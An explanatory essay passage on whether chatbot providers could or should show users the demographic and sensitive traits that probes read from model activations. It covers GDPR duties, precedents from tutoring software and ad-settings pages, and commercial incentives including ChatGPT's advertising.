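Displaying an inference removes most of the doubt about whether it is personal data. Once a probe has turned the model's activations into "female, 80 percent", the provider has an assessment of a particular user, much like an examiner's comment on a candidate's answers. If the provider logs the reading, it also has to justify keeping it, protect it and eventually delete it. A company that shows users its chatbot's inferences may therefore have more duties than one that never examines them, but it could reduce the burden by computing readings only while the panel is open and discarding them afterwards.

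Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) cites a Court of Justice ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, under which the same data can be personal for one organization but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. An outside research laboratory that received activations without account details might be in that position. But if it could decode the activations into a description of a retired judge in a small town, it might be able to identify the user.

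### When an inferred trait gets special protection

The GDPR generally forbids companies from processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. TalkTuner's four attributes (age, gender, education and income) aren't on the list, so they would not normally get this protection, although an inference about a user's religion or illness would.

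A trait can qualify for protection even if the user never stated it. In *OT* (2022), the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner could indirectly reveal their sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it added that the protection doesn't depend on whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it.

Taken literally, these rulings could cover much ordinary conversation, since even a request for low-salt recipes might reveal a heart condition. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on targeting social media users are narrower. Under them, sorting people into a sensitive category counts as processing sensitive data, even if the category is wrong, but holding data that could reveal a sensitive trait doesn't automatically count. A probe for religion clearly sorts people. It is unsettled whether a chatbot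 also does so when its activations shape its answers but nobody reads them.

To show sensitive readings, a provider could ask for explicit consent when a user opens that part of the panel. This would resemble Claude's choice about sensitive memories, except that the user would be agreeing to an inference as well as to storage.

### How access and correction would apply

People can ask a company for a copy of their personal data and have inaccurate data corrected. EU regulators' guidelines on profiling, revised in 2018, apply these rights to the conclusions a company draws about a person as well as to the data behind them. ChatGPT's stored age estimate is a good example of such a conclusion, and OpenAI provides an email address for objecting to it.

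The right to a copy is hard to apply to live activations, because a company normally has a month to answer a request and the activations no longer exist by then. The company would have to supply any readings it had logged, but it probably wouldn't have to rerun an old conversation to produce new ones.

Correction raises a harder problem, because "female, 80 percent" isn't plainly false about a man. In an example from the profiling guidelines, a computer places a patient in a group at high risk of heart disease. The classification may be statistically correct even if he never becomes ill, though he can add a statement of his own. In *Deldits* (2025), a case about a public register that had recorded a refugee's gender wrongly, the Court of Justice said that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data.

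A reading of "female" for a man is inaccurate if the chatbot's provider uses it to tailor advice to him, and the provider should correct it. The same reading is accurate if its purpose is to show what the chatbot inferred and it matches that inference. A log of past readings could then be a correct record of a mistake, and the user might be able to annotate the log but not rewrite it.

European law could therefore probably make a provider disclose and correct the inferences it stores. A duty to build a live panel is much harder to find in that law. Weaver quotes the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who wrote that "we could ask or demand" that operators share what their models have inferred about users and let users correct it. Making that demand enforceable would probably take new legislation.

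On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position on amending the GDPR. Lewis Silkin reports that the position keeps the definition of personal data and clarifies when that definition covers data stripped of names. The privacy group noyb says the text would often take user IDs and tracking IDs outside the law, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

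Two other changes matter more for a dashboard. The first would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI, so they would often not need consent. The second, described in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, would allow some use of sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems, with safeguards. Both would make it easier for companies to infer users' traits without asking them. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its position, so neither is law.

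### Earlier profiles that people could edit

Tutoring software has shown students its estimates of their knowledge since at least the 1990s. Mr Collins, a system that Susan Bull and colleagues described in 1995, taught pronoun placement in European Portuguese. It displayed its confidence in the student's grasp of each rule beside the student's own confidence, and a student who disagreed could try to change its estimate by answering test questions. Testing suits skills, because students can misjudge their own, but a user who says he is a man shouldn't have to pass a test to get suggestions for men's clothes.

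The measured benefits in teaching are uneven. Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven (2017) ran two classroom experiments with 302 pupils using an algebra tutor. In the first, pupils who could see the tutor's model of their skills learned more. In the second, which was larger, seeing the model helped only pupils who also had some say in which problems came next. Seeing the profile may therefore help mainly when people can act on it, which counts in favour of TalkTuner's controls.

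Advertising offers a closer precedent, because companies inferred the profile for their own purposes and then let people edit it. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), Amit Datta and colleagues tested Google's ad settings page with simulated users. They set the gender to male for 500 users and female for another 500, and Google showed ads for a coaching service for highly paid jobs 1,852 times to the men and 318 times to the women. The setting did affect the ads, but the difference looked discriminatory, and the team couldn't tell whether Google, the advertisers or something else had caused it.

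They also found that visiting websites about substance abuse changed the ads but not the preferences page. The page therefore left out some of what determined the ads, and a user who checked it would have had no warning of this. A panel limited to TalkTuner's four attributes could mislead people in the same way.

Many people never find such pages. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American Facebook users in 2018, 74 percent hadn't known that the site kept a list of their interests and traits until Pew directed them to it. About half were uncomfortable with the list once they saw it.

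### Whether a provider would want to offer it

A dashboard could help users find out why advice didn't suit them, correct the problem, and sometimes discover a bias. The provider would benefit if those corrections produced better answers and fewer people gave up on the product. Some people value this sort of control. In a forum thread called *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user said that ChatGPT's explicit memory system was a big part of why they had stayed with it. That comment is weak evidence of demand for a dashboard, because it comes from one enthusiast and concerns text memories.

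Users may take offence at what a chatbot infers about them, which is a commercial risk. Some adults whom ChatGPT took for teenagers resented both the mistake and having to give more personal details to correct it, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. A panel that let users correct mistakes with one click would avoid the need for more personal details, and keeping it closed by default would reduce resentment of the mistakes themselves.

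The company's lawyers might object to keeping the records, because a log showing that the chatbot had classified someone as a child just before giving them sexual content would be awkward evidence in court. Discarding the readings would protect users' privacy but make complaints harder to investigate. Refusing to look at the activations is also not a reliable defence, since a provider may be responsible for what its chatbot does either way. Not looking may still seem safer to a company that doesn't yet face such a claim.

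Making bias visible would benefit the public but expose the provider to criticism. A user could switch "male" to "female", take screenshots of the two answers and publish them within minutes. Outsiders can already test a chatbot by changing the words of a prompt, but the dashboard would make this much easier. The provider could reply that one pair of answers proves little. A company that wanted to find such problems could use the dashboard internally first, which would reduce both the risk of releasing it and the need to do so.

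Advertising makes the provider's interests harder to separate from the user's. ChatGPT began showing ads in the United States in February 2026, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced their arrival in 31 more countries that August. The announcement tells marketers that people explain to ChatGPT "what matters to them, and the constraints they face." Zittrain gives the example of a car dealer's chatbot that works out how much a customer is ready to spend. An estimate of the customer's wealth that helps the customer get sensible suggestions would also help the dealer set a price.

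OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ads don't influence the chatbot's answers, that they run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks. Users can see the topics behind their ads, delete that data and turn personalization off. When personalization is on, OpenAI may use past chats and memory to choose ads. Nothing in this description suggests that OpenAI uses the model's activations to do so. But someone who pinned their socioeconomic status to "high" to get better hotel suggestions would give the company clearer information than any probe could infer, and would need to know whether it could affect their ads.

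The law gives European users some protection here. Regulators fined Meta €390 million in 2023 after rejecting its claim that personalized ads were part of its contract with users, according to Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe*. Meta then argued that it had a legitimate interest in showing the ads, but that failed too. OpenAI relies on consent in Europe and did not initially offer personalized ads there. But noyb's founder, Max Schrems, says the amendment now under negotiation could make personalized advertising lawful without consent if companies use AI to do it.

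Giving users control can also make advertising more effective. Catherine Tucker (2014) studied a social network that gave its users more control over their personal information partway through an advertising experiment. Afterwards, users were about twice as likely to click on ads that openly used their personal details, although the network hadn't changed how it targeted ads. A chatbot company might therefore offer the panel to make people more comfortable with targeted ads. The simplest safeguard would be a binding promise to use readings and pins only to produce the current answer.

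### Latent Mirror and long-term profiles

The incentives and the legal problems both grow if the profile lasts for years. Huang and colleagues explore this possibility with an imagined tool called Latent Mirror, which would draw on conversations with an assistant, phone and computer use, and connected devices. For example, if the assistant suggested low-sodium recipes because it had inferred a chronic illness, the tool would show the user the old messages behind that inference. The user could then suppress the internal feature for the illness to see whether the recipes changed.

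That last step would make it more informative than a memory page or TalkTuner's percentages, because the user could test the explanation instead of just reading it. If the recipes stayed the same, the illness was probably the wrong explanation, although the model might have encoded it in a way the tool missed. But before running the test, the user would already have read that the model had inferred they were ill.

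Huang and colleagues also imagine edits that persist. Activations disappear once the computation ends or the server clears its temporary storage, so the product would have to save each edit and reapply it in every conversation. A saved instruction to ignore a user's suspected kidney disease is a record about their health. It would probably need the special protection described above, and it would be valuable to an insurer or an advertiser. Deleting the old message about the symptom would leave less health information stored, but the assistant might make the same inference from the next message about it.

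They recommend that such tools respect the rights of access, correction, erasure and data portability, which lets people take their data to another service. Portability would be difficult to apply to inferred traits. EU regulators' guidelines limit it to data that people have provided, including records of their activity, and exclude what a company infers from that data. A user could take years of messages to a rival chatbot but would have no clear right to take the profile inferred from them. Even if the company handed over the profile, the new model would have different activations, so only a description in words would be useful.
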